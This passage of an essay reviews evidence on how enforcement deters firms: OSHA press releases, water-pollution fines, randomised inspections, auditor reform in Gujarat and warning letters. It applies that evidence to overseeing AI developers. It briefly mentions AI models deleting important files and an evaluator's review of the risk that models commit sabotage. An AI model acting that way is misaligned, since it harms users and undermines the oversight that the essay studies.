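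Press releases also had a larger effect where the local newspaper was likely to cover them. Small papers covered the releases more often than large ones. Among workplaces 5 to 50 km away, a release reduced violations by 1.29 where the main newspaper served few postal areas and by 0.42 where it served many. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) found that after a newspaper closed, violations at local facilities of listed companies rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. This supports the idea that managers behave better when a reporter might write about them.

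Some employers also feared losing customers. Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, where Johnson worked, reported that Starbucks dropped a flavouring manufacturer a week after OSHA publicised the manufacturer's violations. Michaels also said that company lawyers had told him their clients worried more about a press release than a fine, although he had an interest in repeating this.

None of these costs easily explains the response if managers calculated as Becker assumed. With about 1% of workplaces inspected each year and 1% of inspections reaching the cutoff, an average workplace had roughly a one in ten thousand chance of qualifying for a release each year. Spending $1,000 a year to avoid that risk would make sense only if a manager expected a release to cost at least $10 million. Dangerous workplaces ran a higher risk, since accidents and complaints attract inspectors, but many managers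 must also have overestimated it. The actual risk of a planned inspection hardly changed after a release. By contrast, in Dilmé and Garrett's model, firms behave better after a conviction because inspectors are in fact more likely to be active.

### Objections, and years with fewer releases

Edwin Foulke, who headed OSHA from 2006 to 2008 and later represented employers, told Safety+Health that too many things affect safety to credit press releases for improvements. Comparing workplaces on either side of the cutoff largely addresses this objection, because those other things should be the same on both sides. Johnson also tested false cutoffs and found no effect at any of them. Before 2009, when only two regions used the $40,000 cutoff, violations fell near workplaces with penalties above it in those regions but not elsewhere. Johnson has published his data and code, but there seems to be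 no independent replication.

Foulke's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that an employer with many small violations never reached $40,000 in penalties and so never appeared in a release, however unsafe the workplace was.

Employers also complained that OSHA publicised accusations before they could contest them. Bloomberg Law's *OSHA Information Throttle Threatens Worker Safety, Advocates Say* (2020) describes a Wisconsin firm that sued, saying it had lost customers, after OSHA mistakenly cited it instead of a company with a similar name. Publicity can also make cases more expensive, because a company that has already suffered the bad press has less to lose by fighting the fine. The law firm Parker Poe (2020), in a note republished by JD Supra, observed that releases often hardened employers' positions and made settlement more difficult.

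Later administrations issued far fewer releases. Feldman (2017), in *Cone of Silence on enforcement news from U.S. Labor Department*, counted 33 in November 2016 and none in the six weeks after Donald Trump's inauguration. Johnson told Corporate Crime Reporter that the number eventually fell from a few dozen a month to four or five. In September 2020 the Labor Department told its agencies not to announce most new citations until legal proceedings had ended. Humber (2025), in *When OSHA stops talking, workers pay the price*, noted that the releases stopped again in January 2025, but OSHA's *News Releases* page shows it publicising citations in the summer of 2026.

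If Johnson is right, safety should have worsened during the quiet periods, particularly in strongly unionised areas. Nobody seems to have tested this. Testing it for 2025 would be difficult because OSHA also inspected less that year. Mondaq's *Fewer OSHA Inspections Causing Alarm* quotes a letter saying that OSHA carried out 20% fewer inspections from April to September than in the same months of 2024.

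### What AI companies have in common with these workplaces

AI developers, like the neighbouring workplaces in Johnson's study, follow news about one another. Distance should matter less to them than to building contractors, because the national and trade press cover the whole industry. Sector boundaries may matter more. A frontier developer could read about a fine on a company that sells companion chatbots to teenagers and decide, as employers in other sectors apparently did, that the fine is irrelevant to its own work.

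In a small industry, each announcement also has fewer firms to influence. The figure of 210 depends on 311 inspections of similar workplaces. If an agency inspected each of twenty AI developers once in three years, and a press release had the same proportional effect, the release would deter as much as about 13 inspections. That would still be useful to an agency that can bring only one case a year.

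People also learned new information from OSHA's releases, including that OSHA had begun to publicise violations. The managers of a leading AI company already expect the press to report their mistakes, so one more critical story may change little. A regulator's announcement would add more if it revealed something that only an investigator could find, for example that a developer never ran a test it had claimed to run.

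Pressure from employees is the most promising part of the comparison. Experienced AI researchers are scarce, and one with an offer from a competitor has bargaining power without a union. If enough of them care about safety, a developer might run a test to keep them, even when the legal penalty for skipping it is trivial. Johnson suggested to the American Economic Association that social media could partly replace local newspapers, and mentioned employees at Google and Starbucks who were already using it to expose bad practices.

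A factory worker who reads about missing machine guards worries about being injured, but most of the harm from an unsafe AI model would fall on people outside the company. A researcher who objects is therefore acting mainly on principle, and may own shares that lose value if a release is delayed. The researchers who care most about safety may also move to a more careful competitor, which would punish the developer but leave fewer people inside to insist on safety tests.

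An AI developer's customers probably put less pressure on it than its employees do. Starbucks could find another flavouring supplier within days, but a business that has built its software around one developer's model may need months to switch. The business also has little reason to switch if it suspects that the other developers skip the same tests.

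## Fines and warnings for water pollution in the United States

Johnson's study of press releases left open how a penalty itself affects other firms, a question that research on American water pollution comes closer to answering. The Clean Water Act of 1972 requires large plants to hold permits that limit their discharges into rivers and lakes. State agencies do most of the enforcement, with loose oversight from the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and seldom fine a plant for exceeding its limits.

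### How one fine affected other mills

Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, followed 217 large pulp and paper mills under 23 regulators between 1988 and 1996. They looked at two pollutants, suspended solids and organic matter that uses up oxygen as it decays. The mills committed 423 violations and regulators issued 24 fines, about one for every 18 violations. A violator's chance of a fine was therefore close to the 5% in the example of the agency that brings one case a year. The fines averaged $48,000, or about $2,700 per violation when spread across all violations.

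Shimshack and Ward estimated how a fine on any mill in a regulator's jurisdiction changed the chance that a mill there would exceed its limits in a given month during the following year. They separately estimated any additional effect on the fined mill. They controlled for inspections, seasons, the local economy and lasting differences between states, so the result mainly reflects changes over time in the same places.

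A single fine reduced the chance of a violation across the jurisdiction by about 64% in the following year. Other mills reacted almost as strongly as the one fined. Including that mill's additional response raised the reduction only to 67%, and the difference was not statistically significant. The estimated reduction in the second year was about 27%, which was also not statistically significant.

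These percentages are large partly because violations were rare. The average regulator recorded about two a year from these mills, so a two-thirds reduction means one or two fewer violations a year. The estimate also depends on only 24 fines, all issued by eight of the regulators.

Violations might also have fallen without the fines if regulators issued them after unusually bad periods. But unexplained bad performance at a mill tended to fade within about three months, and the average fine came more than five months after the violation. A simple comparison without the statistical model gave a similar result, with violation rates 62% lower in the years after a fine than in other years.

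Regulators also took 44 formal actions that carried no fine, such as administrative orders and notices of noncompliance. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from these on the recipients or on other mills. Forty-four actions are too few to rule out a modest effect, but they were more serious than ordinary warning letters, which the study did not count.

*General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan, 2005) describes an electroplating executive in Denver whose firm kept discharging metals into the city's sewers despite 56 warnings over ten years. The case ended with a 12-month jail sentence. This seems to conflict with Nyborg and Telle's account of Norway, where a letter was usually enough. The difference may be in what recipients expected to happen next, since the first 55 warnings had given the Denver executive little reason to expect jail.

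An extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine did. But regulators already inspected each mill about once a year, and the study could only estimate the effect of somewhat more or fewer inspections, so it does not show that regulators could have stopped inspecting.

### Mills already within their limits

Fines also led mills that were already complying to discharge less. A later study, *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward 2007), examined discharges as well as violations at 251 mills in 28 states. The average mill discharged less than 40% of the organic matter its permit allowed, and about 30% of the solids. In the year after a regulator fined another mill in the same state, average discharges fell by about 6% for organic matter and 8% for solids. Mills near their limits made the largest cuts, but cleaner mills also discharged less.

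In Becker's model, a firm has reason to react to another firm's fine only if it might break the rules itself. A paper mill always runs some risk of doing so, because it treats its wastewater with microorganisms that are sensitive to temperature, acidity and light. About half of the violations for organic matter came from mills that typically discharged less than half of what they were allowed. A manager who thinks fines have become more likely therefore has reason to keep a wider safety margin. Consistent with this explanation, mills with a higher risk of accidentally releasing too much organic matter responded more strongly. The fall in solids seems to have been partly a side effect of reducing organic matter, since the same treatment removes both.

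Shimshack and Ward randomly reassigned the fines to other mills to test whether the result could be a coincidence, and the effect disappeared. The mills also changed their practices, releasing less pollution into the water. An AI developer whose test scores vary between runs could respond similarly by keeping its models further below a danger threshold. It would have less reason to do so if the regulator would never learn of a score above the threshold.

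### Why rare fines can work here

Large mills must measure their own discharges and report them every month. A regulator can compare the reports with the permits without sending anyone to the mill, so it learns of most violations even though it punishes few of them. Outsiders can count the violations too. The advocacy group Public Interest Network (2018) found that major industrial facilities exceeded their permits more than 8,100 times in 21 months, often without penalty.

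Managers could lie in these reports, but an employee who deliberately falsifies one can go to prison, whereas the company pays the fine for an excessive discharge. Inspectors also check the mills' records and equipment and sometimes take their own samples.

Shimshack and Ward tested whether mills understated their discharges by comparing their reports from months with and without an inspection. Mills that normally understated them should have reported higher figures when an inspector was there to check, but the paper found no significant difference. The same was true after fines, when mills had more reason to lie. The test could have missed some cheating because inspectors had to discuss each visit with managers beforehand, so a mill could have cleaned up for the visit and then reported honestly.

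The effect of a fine on other firms depends heavily on this reporting. Suppose a violation is worth $10 million to a firm, a sanction costs $100 million, and seeing another firm fined leads managers to raise their estimate of the chance that a violation known to the regulator will be punished from 6% to 18%. If firms report every violation, the expected penalty rises from $6 million to $18 million, and breaking the rule is no longer profitable. If the regulator discovers only 5% of violations, the expected penalty rises from $300,000 to $900,000, and breaking the rule is still very profitable.

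A skipped safety test is closer to the second case. A rule requiring AI developers to report serious incidents would reveal some failures, but a developer can skip a test without an incident following. The nearest equivalent to a mill's monthly report would be a regular filing that lists each required test and its result, and anyone who falsified it would be personally liable.

### Harsher treatment for repeat violators

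American regulators of air pollution use a version of Harrington's watch list. The EPA can designate a plant with serious or repeated violations as a "high priority violator", which brings more inspections, higher fines and deadlines for repairs. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes a Texas refinery that received this status in 2011, after someone caused a benzene leak by closing a valve that should have stayed open. When the refinery had another small release the next year, its fine was double what it would otherwise have been. The designation ended in 2013, after the refinery had invested twice in pollution control and monitoring.

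Blundell and colleagues used records of more than 100,000 plants from 2007 to 2013 to estimate how costly fines, inspections, priority status and investment in cleaner equipment were to plants. For the most common type of plant, an investment was as costly as a $450,000 fine. They then simulated how plants would behave under other rules.

In one simulation, regulators ignored plants' histories and gave the same fine to all violators in the same region and industry with similar potential for harm. Total fines were the same as under the existing system, but damage from pollution rose by 164%, and the share of plants with priority status rose from 1.4% to 31%. In another simulation, regulators also ignored history but raised fines until pollution was no worse than under the existing system. Total fines had to rise by 519%. The existing system, with low fines for most violators and a credible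 threat of much higher ones for those that fail to fix the problem, therefore achieved the same result with much lower total fines.

These figures are model estimates with wide margins of error. The model assumes that managers correctly anticipate how regulators will treat them, and it leaves out small improvements to a plant's operations. Enforcement was also far from sparse, since regulators inspected almost 10% of plants every quarter. The case shows how a regulator that already has inspectors can rely less on fines.

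More direct evidence comes from a public list of priority violators that were slow to resolve their violations. Evans (2016), in *The Clean Air Act Watch List*, estimated that a plant's chance of a violation fell by 10 to 15 percentage points when the EPA put it on the list, and by 15 to 23 points because the list was published. As with OSHA's press releases, publicity seems to have added to the effect of official scrutiny.

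When Blundell and colleagues doubled the fines for priority violators, who already faced the harshest penalties, pollution damage in their model fell by only 3.3%. For water pollution, Shimshack and Ward (2018) concluded that one more sanction deters ten times as many violations if regulators direct it at plants that seldom offend. These plants are not especially sensitive to threats, but regulators can threaten them with few additional fines. Raising the chance of a fine by ten percentage points requires about ten more fines a year for a group that commits 100 violations, but at most one more for a group that commits ten. This resembles Kleiman's argument that a threat takes few resources to maintain once most firms comply.

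### Competitors under another regulator

A fine can also increase pollution elsewhere. *Enforcement Spillovers* (Evans, Gilpatric and Shimshack, 2018) found that penalties under the Clean Water Act reduced pollution at other facilities under the same regulator but increased it at facilities in the same industry under a different regulator. Increases in nearby states offset about half of the reduction in the state that issued the fine.

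Competition between plants explains this. When a state becomes stricter, its plants may spend more on treatment or produce less, so their prices rise or their sales fall. Some customers switch to competitors in the next state, where the risk of a fine has not changed, and those competitors produce and pollute more. Plants in the stricter state can also gain customers from competitors, but they have a new reason to fear a fine, and on average this reduces their pollution more than the extra business increases it.

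This finding is less certain than the one about plants under the same regulator. In an earlier version of their paper, Evans and colleagues called the evidence for the increase "suggestive". Dasgupta, Huynh and Xia (2021), in *Joining Forces*, found that toxic emissions fell for three years at plants within 100 miles of a direct competitor's plant that the EPA had sanctioned. The two results are compatible, because plants this close often share a regulator and may expect its inspectors to visit them next. Emissions fell more after heavier penalties and in areas where the EPA had taken no action for five years. They later rose again, except at plants near the offices of socially responsible funds that owned the company's shares.

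For AI developers, the boundary that matters is the limit of the regulator's authority. If a state can sanction only the developers based there, a fine could send customers to competitors in other states, especially since software is easier to supply from a distance than paper. This is less of a problem if the regulator's rules cover every developer that sells in its territory.

### How firm the finding is

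Most reviewers accept that fining one firm for pollution deters others. An EPA white paper lists this effect, known as general deterrence, as substantial and strongly supported by earlier research. Shimshack summarised two reviews for the University of Virginia's Darden business school, one from 2011 with the economist Wayne Gray and one of his own from 2014. He reported that fines improved compliance at the plants that paid them and at others in the same state, while informal actions such as telephone calls and warning letters had limited effects. The evidence for voluntary and cooperative programmes was much more ambiguous.

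However, Shimshack wrote or co-wrote many of the studies behind this conclusion, and the best-known estimates come from a single industry. Earnhart and Friesen studied chemical plants under the same law and found that a small increase in enforcement was followed by more pollution where enforcement had been weak. Simpson and colleagues found no consistent effect of punitive sanctions across corporate crime as a whole, but few of those offences are covered by monthly reports from the company, as water pollution is.

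Thornton and colleagues checked whether managers notice when a regulator punishes another firm. They chose eight severe penalties that the EPA had announced in 2000 and telephoned the person responsible for environmental compliance at 233 facilities in the same industries and areas. Only 42% recognised the case from their own industry, although 89% could recall that some company had paid a penalty in the past year or two.

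Managers also knew little about the size of the penalties. The project's final report, *Tracking Deterrent Messages in Environmental Enforcement* by Kagan, Thornton and Gunningham, found that 68% of those who guessed the fine in their industry's case put it at about a tenth of the true figure or less. The news media were partly responsible. Of 40 EPA announcements the report traced, only ten received wide coverage, which generally required a fine of more than $4 million.

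Even so, 63% of the firms said they had acted in response to a penalty against another firm. Most had reviewed their environmental programmes, and about a third of all respondents had changed equipment. Managers reported these actions themselves and may have overstated them. Respondents who recognised the case, or who thought detection more likely, were no more likely to have acted, which is hard to explain if fear of punishment was the main motive.

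Thornton and colleagues conclude that news of a penalty usually reminds firms to check for lapses and reassures them that competitors who cheat get caught. For *Motivating Management*, Gunningham, Thornton and Kagan (2004) conducted longer interviews with chemical and electroplating firms. One manager told them, "You either comply or get out of the business." They found that years of steady inspection and enforcement influenced managers far more than any single case.

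Two things may explain how one fine could reduce violations by two-thirds even though most managers would not remember it. An average jurisdiction in Shimshack and Ward's first study had only nine or ten mills, so news of a fine could spread more easily than among the hundreds of small firms in some other industries. A reminder may also be enough to prevent violations caused by poor maintenance or inattention. Their data cannot show whether managers acted out of fear or because they were reminded to check their equipment.

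A new AI regulator could not rely on reminders as much. By the time of the survey, American agencies had been enforcing environmental law for more than 25 years, and most managers took compliance for granted. Kagan and colleagues caution that individual penalties may matter more in a young programme, and that their findings have little bearing on firms that deliberately break the law. If a developer knowingly skips a test to release a model a month earlier, a competitor's fine would have to change its estimate of the risk of being penalised, since it already knows the rule.

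## Adding inspections in California and Gujarat

American water regulators could rely on a few fines because the mills reported their own discharges every month. An agency without such reports has to find violations itself, so the main alternative to making examples of a few violators is to inspect more often. Economists have tested the effect of inspections by assigning them at random in two places. Inspections reduced workplace injuries in California, but doubling them in Gujarat, India, barely reduced pollution.

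### Random inspections in California

The effect of an inspection is hard to measure because inspectors often visit workplaces that have just had an accident, and injuries there usually fall afterwards even without a visit. From 1996 to 2006, however, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 eligible ones that the agency had not chosen. Each inspected workplace had a match in the same industry and region with a similar number of employees.

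Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected firms relative to their matches, and the cost of compensating injured workers fell by 26%. Levine (2012) told Congress there was evidence that the improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period studied.

The researchers counted compensation claims because the injury logs that employers must keep can be unreliable. Inspectors often find gaps in the logs and order firms to fill them, which makes injuries appear to rise. Levine recalled that in the late 1980s OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. Reported injury rates at very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled. If the fines caused this, they made records more accurate across an industry but did not necessarily make anyone safer.

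Inspections did not noticeably harm the firms. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected firms had closed, compared with 5.6% of their matches. Inspected firms had 2.7% higher employment and 0.2% higher sales, though neither difference was statistically significant. The employment result is fairly reassuring because its 95% confidence interval runs from a 0.5% loss to a 5.8% gain. The interval for sales is much wider and includes a fall of 8.4%.

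By Levine's figures, an inspection saved about $33,000 in compensation costs over five years. A federal inspection cost about $3,400 in the 2000s, according to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a review by Arnold Ventures. The foundation funded a larger study of OSHA by the same three economists.

That study used a lottery that OSHA ran among workplaces with very high injury rates, and it covered 13,251 of them. Under the preregistered analysis plan, an inspection reduced serious injuries by an estimated 4% over about four years, which narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07). Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023), in *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, later reported a 9% reduction over five years. Part of the gap may arise because OSHA inspected about a quarter of the comparison workplaces within three years anyway,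 and the 4% estimate doesn't adjust for this.

The lottery also let the researchers test whether inspections had effects beyond the inspected site. *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2017) reports that one inspection reduced the rate of serious injuries at the same company's other sites by 2.2% over four years, and by 7.7% at those in the same region. The researchers could not detect an effect on other companies, even those in the same industry and postal area. OSHA's press releases, by contrast, improved compliance at neighbouring firms. A routine inspection seldom makes the news, so competitors may never hear of it, but the company's own managers do. They also had a reason to react, because OSHA gave priority to inspecting a company's other sites after it found a grave violation at one.

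Random inspections therefore seem to produce specific deterrence but little general deterrence. This is a serious limitation for an agency that oversees millions of workplaces. It matters less with frontier developers, because an agency could visit all of them.

### Twice as many visits in Gujarat

Gujarat's pollution control board regulates about 20,000 plants and can order a plant to close or have its water and electricity cut off. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the board to double the inspection rate at half of 960 plants, chosen at random rather than by the board. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which reports came from the experiment, so they had no reason to treat those plants differently.

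Compliance improved only slightly. The *Supplement to “The Value of Regulatory Discretion”* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that about 60% of pollution readings at plants with normal inspections were within the limit at the end of the experiment. Extra inspections raised this share by about 2.5 percentage points among plants that received no other treatment, and average pollution hardly changed. Letters the researchers sent to remind some plants of their obligations had no significant effect.

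In the description of their replication data, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues write that the board often penalised extreme violators, so they reject the explanation that it was too timid to punish anyone. In the year before the experiment, it issued roughly 18 citations and six closure orders for every 100 inspections of the plants that later formed the comparison group. A closure order stopped production, while a citation required the plant to provide an explanation but cost it nothing directly.

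The supplement describes a plant that made changes after the board ordered it to close, but not after inspections alone. An inspector visited in September 2008, and the plant did nothing. Four months later the board ordered the plant to close, and within 16 days the plant had installed new equipment. Inspectors returned twice, the board apparently found the improvement inadequate, and in May 2009 it ordered the plant to close again. Within eight days the plant had changed its production process.

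The extra visits rarely led to closure orders because they found fewer extreme violators than the visits the board chose itself. When the board could choose, it visited half the plants less than once a year and those it expected to be the dirtiest as often as ten times. Duflo and colleagues modeled these choices and estimated that an inspection chosen by the board reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. A visit to a plant slightly over its limit could end with just a citation, since the board reserved closure for much worse cases.

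Officials achieved this even though their information about pollution was poor, and the model suggests that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. In the United States, Johnson and colleagues similarly estimated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by using machine learning to pick the workplaces where an inspection would help most. Picking those with the highest predicted injury rates would have done nearly as well.

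Differences in the industries and violations may explain why random visits helped in California but not much in Gujarat. The California inspectors visited only dangerous industries, and many safety hazards are easy to see and cheap to fix. An employer also saves money when fewer workers are hurt, so a visit may reveal an improvement that was worth making anyway. A Gujarat textile plant gains nothing by treating its wastewater, and its managers may already know that its discharge exceeds the limit. The inspector tells them little, and they will act only if they expect a penalty. An AI developer that knowingly skips a safety test is more like the textile plant.

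### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

Gujarat's board also received reports from private auditors, who visited the more polluting plants three times a year and measured their discharges. Each plant chose its auditor and paid for the report. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than proper measurements cost, so some auditors presumably invented the numbers.

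In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different auditing arrangement at 473 plants, all of which were also in the inspection trial. For a random half, the researchers assigned each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. An independent technical agency then visited unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the agency's.

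Under the old arrangement, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by 80%. The same firms were auditing plants under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully only where the new rules applied, so the auditors had not become more honest in general.

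Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report. Better information therefore reduced pollution when doubling the number of inspections did not, at many of the same plants and under the same regulator. The researchers introduced the random assignment, the fixed fee and the repeat measurements together, so the trial cannot show which mattered most. They have some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped.

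In a 2012 draft of the paper, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues added that auditors lied most about the pollutants most likely to bring a sanction. This complicates the case for exemplary enforcement, because a large fine on one plant makes a false report more valuable to all the others. Where firms choose their own auditors, severe fines may lead to more false reports along with any compliance they produce.

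### When another visit is worth making

A visit affects a firm's decision only if the inspector recognises the violation and the agency acts on it. Suppose skipping a test is worth $10 million to a developer, the law caps the fine at $50 million, and the agency sanctions half of the violations it finds. An inspector who sees only published documents might recognise a skipped test on 2% of visits. One visit a year then creates an expected penalty of $500,000, and a second raises it to about $1 million. If the inspector can read the test records and recognises the violation half the time, one visit creates an expected penalty of $12.5 million. That is more than the developer gains by skipping the test, so it runs the test.

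An agency with a small staff would do better to get the legal power to demand records and hire one person who can read them than to send two people who cannot read them.

### What an inspection of a frontier developer would examine

No regulator has a limit for AI models as simple as milligrams of waste per litre. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what an inspector would look at instead. It is a proposal published in January by researchers from universities, policy institutes and organisations that test AI models. Some of them could gain work if developers or governments adopted the proposal.

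They want auditors to check a developer's claims about safety and security, and to judge its practices against its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. The audits would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as criminals using a model for cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as a model deleting important files; theft of the model or its users' data; and harm to people through their relationship with the model, such as becoming dependent on a chatbot or being encouraged to injure themselves.

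An audit would examine the whole company, including models that only its own staff use. Brundage and colleagues argue that testing a released model in isolation can miss dangers that come from weak security or from managers who overrule their safety staff. Auditors would therefore need to interview employees and see the model's internal workings, its training processes, and the company's records of governance and computing use. An auditor could then check, for example, a developer's claim that it had tested whether a model could help someone make biological weapons. The auditor could ask for the results, confirm from computing records that the tests ran before the release and on the right version, and ask the staff who ran them whether anyone had told them to stop early.

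The proposal grades audits on four levels. At the first, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly vouch for a single system. The second requires more confidential information and a wider view of the company, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues concede that the third and fourth levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. Developers determined to deceive an auditor could therefore still succeed, and they are the ones who most need to be deterred.

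At the end of 2025, most outside evaluators had only the access that any customer had. Developers decided whether to take part, and could influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. However, government institutes in Britain and the United States tested some models before release and found problems that the developers then fixed. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also reviewed the developer Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first audits to reach their lowest level.

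AI audits also go out of date much faster than factory audits, because a developer can change a model or the software around it within days of an auditor's visit. The proposal therefore combines periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as governance, with new reviews after each major release or serious incident and automated monitoring in between. An audit's conclusions would lapse automatically once their assumptions no longer held. This arrangement is closer to the mills' monthly reports than to an annual inspection.

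### Who would pay the auditor

Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision, because they doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or keep up with the technology. The European Union's AI Office, by contrast, has the power to evaluate models itself. Private auditors usually work for the companies they audit, and Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when an auditor depends on a few large clients. An auditor of frontier developers could hardly avoid such dependence, because there are only a few of these developers.

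Their safeguards include disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that prevent developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before anyone moves between an auditor and a developer. They also want a supervisory body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They are less definite about payment, and call for urgent work on alternatives to having the developer pay. Gujarat's auditors lied even though the state's rules already included some protections of this kind. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports.

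The Gujarat trial suggests a firmer arrangement, in which developers would pay a levy into a common fund and the regulator would assign auditors and pay them a fixed fee. A second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests, and auditors whose results were confirmed would earn more. Repeating the tests should be easier in one respect than it was in Gujarat, where a plant's discharge could change between the two visits, because a developer can preserve the exact version of a model that the first team tested.

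But two competent teams can get different results from the same model, because finding a dangerous ability depends on skill in drawing it out. Paying auditors for agreement could therefore encourage them to run only the standard tests other teams would run. Random assignment also needs enough qualified auditors with no ties to the developer, and the field is still small. An agency could begin by repeating checks with a definite answer, such as whether a test took place before release.

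The auditor's report must also go to someone who can impose a penalty. In Gujarat, the report went to the board that could close the plant. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the developer's directors and executives, but to regulators only in some cases. If the regulator never learns that a test was skipped, an honest auditor does not increase the expected penalty for skipping it.

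## Warning letters, from drug advertising to chatbots

A lawsuit over a violation can take years, so many agencies start with a warning letter. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, rely heavily on these letters. In 2025, state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, sent similar letters to AI companies.

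In its letters, the FTC gives examples of the advertising it objects to, tells the company to correct the problem immediately, and asks for confirmation within several days. It publishes many of these letters. When it sends one, it has not proved anything in court, and it may or may not take legal action later. FDA letters have a similar status. *Changes in FDA enforcement activities following changes in federal administration*, a study of letters to drug companies, describes them as the agency's first official notice of a violation, which does not commit it to any further step. Letters are quick and inexpensive because no judge has to approve them.

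A warning letter works by changing what the recipient knows. Suppose an agency discovers 5% of violations and sues over half of those. Before the letter, a violator's chance of being sued is 2.5%. After the letter, the company knows the agency has discovered its violation, so the chance is 50% if it continues. If the company believes this, its expected penalty is twenty times as high, even though the agency has not yet sued anyone.

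Other companies have less reason to react. A competitor that has received no letter still has only a 5% chance of discovery, and if the agency always writes before it sues, discovery brings no penalty. The competitor can continue the misconduct until its own letter arrives, then stop and keep what it earned. A policy of always warning first could therefore make every recipient comply and deter nobody else. Nyborg and Telle found that warnings help an agency keep control, but the firms in their example intended to comply and violated only by mistake.

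### Covid cures and drug advertisements

The FTC got its best results with companies that sold false cures for Covid-19. By April 2021 it had sent nearly 400 letters in ten batches, according to the law firm ECJ. Recipients had 48 hours to report how they had responded. After one batch of 30 letters, the FTC announced that all 30 companies had stopped making the claims.

Congress had recently allowed penalties of up to $43,792 per violation for such claims. A seller who expected to make another $10,000 from a false claim would therefore lose money on average by keeping it online if the chance of a single penalty of that size was above 23%. The agency seldom had to carry out its threats. Earlier in the pandemic, an FTC official said that its lawsuits involved only a fraction of the letters, according to SupplySide Supplement Journal's *Federal Trade Commission official describes COVID-19 fraud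 as 'unprecedented'*. In April 2021 the agency had only just brought its first case seeking monetary penalties, according to the FTC staff report *Protecting Consumers*.

However, deleting a sentence from a website takes little effort, and a seller could return under another name. The FTC checked the results itself, without a comparison group of sellers who had received no letter. Sellers may also have complied for reasons other than the threat of a lawsuit. The FTC sent copies of some letters to Facebook, Instagram, Shopify, Twitter and YouTube, where some of the claims had appeared, and a seller could lose a Shopify account within days, long before a case reached court.

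The FTC also said that the letters should persuade other sellers to remove their claims. It is unknown whether they did. The agency was still finding new recipients after a year of letters, but this is only weak evidence that sellers waited for a letter of their own, because the pandemic was also attracting new sellers.

The FDA has a longer record with drug advertising. *A Longitudinal Examination of FDA Warning and Untitled Letters* (Limbu, McKinley and Temperini, 2019) covers twelve years of letters to pharmaceutical companies. The number of letters rose steadily from 2005 to 2010 and then fell sharply. Companies may have started advertising more honestly, or the FDA may have been looking less closely, and a count of letters cannot show which. The types of violation hardly changed. Companies continued to leave out or play down a drug's risks, even though published letters showed that the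 FDA objected to this.

In September 2025 the FDA sent a standard letter to thousands of drug companies and about 100 "cease-and-desist" letters about specific advertisements, according to King & Spalding's *HHS and FDA Declare “Crackdown” on Drug Advertising and Promotion* (2025). Industry lawyers soon disputed the legal basis. Sidley's *New U.S. FDA Letter Contradicts Decades-Old Precedent on Prescription Drug Promotion* (2026) argues that one of the letters that followed contradicted a position the FDA had taken more than 20 years earlier. A company that thinks the agency would lose in court has less reason to obey a letter, but a cautious company may obey even when the agency is wrong about the law, because no judge reviews the agency's claim before it sends the letter.

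Researchers can also easily credit a letter with changes it did not cause. *An Observational Study of Regulatory Violations Related to Online Tobacco Product Marketing* examined FDA letters to 89 retailers, which named 227 products. Only 165 of these were on sale online when the FDA issued the letters. A researcher who found none of the 227 on sale a month later might conclude that the letters had removed them all, although 62 were already unavailable.

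Dietary supplements resemble chatbots more than prescription drugs do, because companies can sell both without first proving they are safe. *Unapproved Pharmaceutical Ingredients Included in Dietary Supplements* explains that the FDA therefore uses complaints, inspections and injury reports to look for dangerous supplements after they go on sale. The FDA can take the most dangerous ones off the market, so its letters threaten a company's sales as well as its reputation.

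### Letters to taxpayers

Tax authorities have tested letters far more rigorously, by choosing at random who receives one. *Nudging for Tax Compliance* (Asatryan and Antinyan, 2024) combined the results of about 70 such trials. Without a letter, about a quarter of taxpayers complied. A simple reminder raised compliance by 2.7 percentage points. Adding an appeal to civic duty to the reminder raised it by another 1.4 points, while adding a warning about enforcement, such as the chance of an audit, instead raised it by another 3.2.

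Of 1,000 taxpayers, roughly 250 would comply without a letter, 277 after a reminder, and 309 after a reminder with a warning. The reminder alone accounts for almost half of the gain. Roughly 690 would still not comply after the warning.

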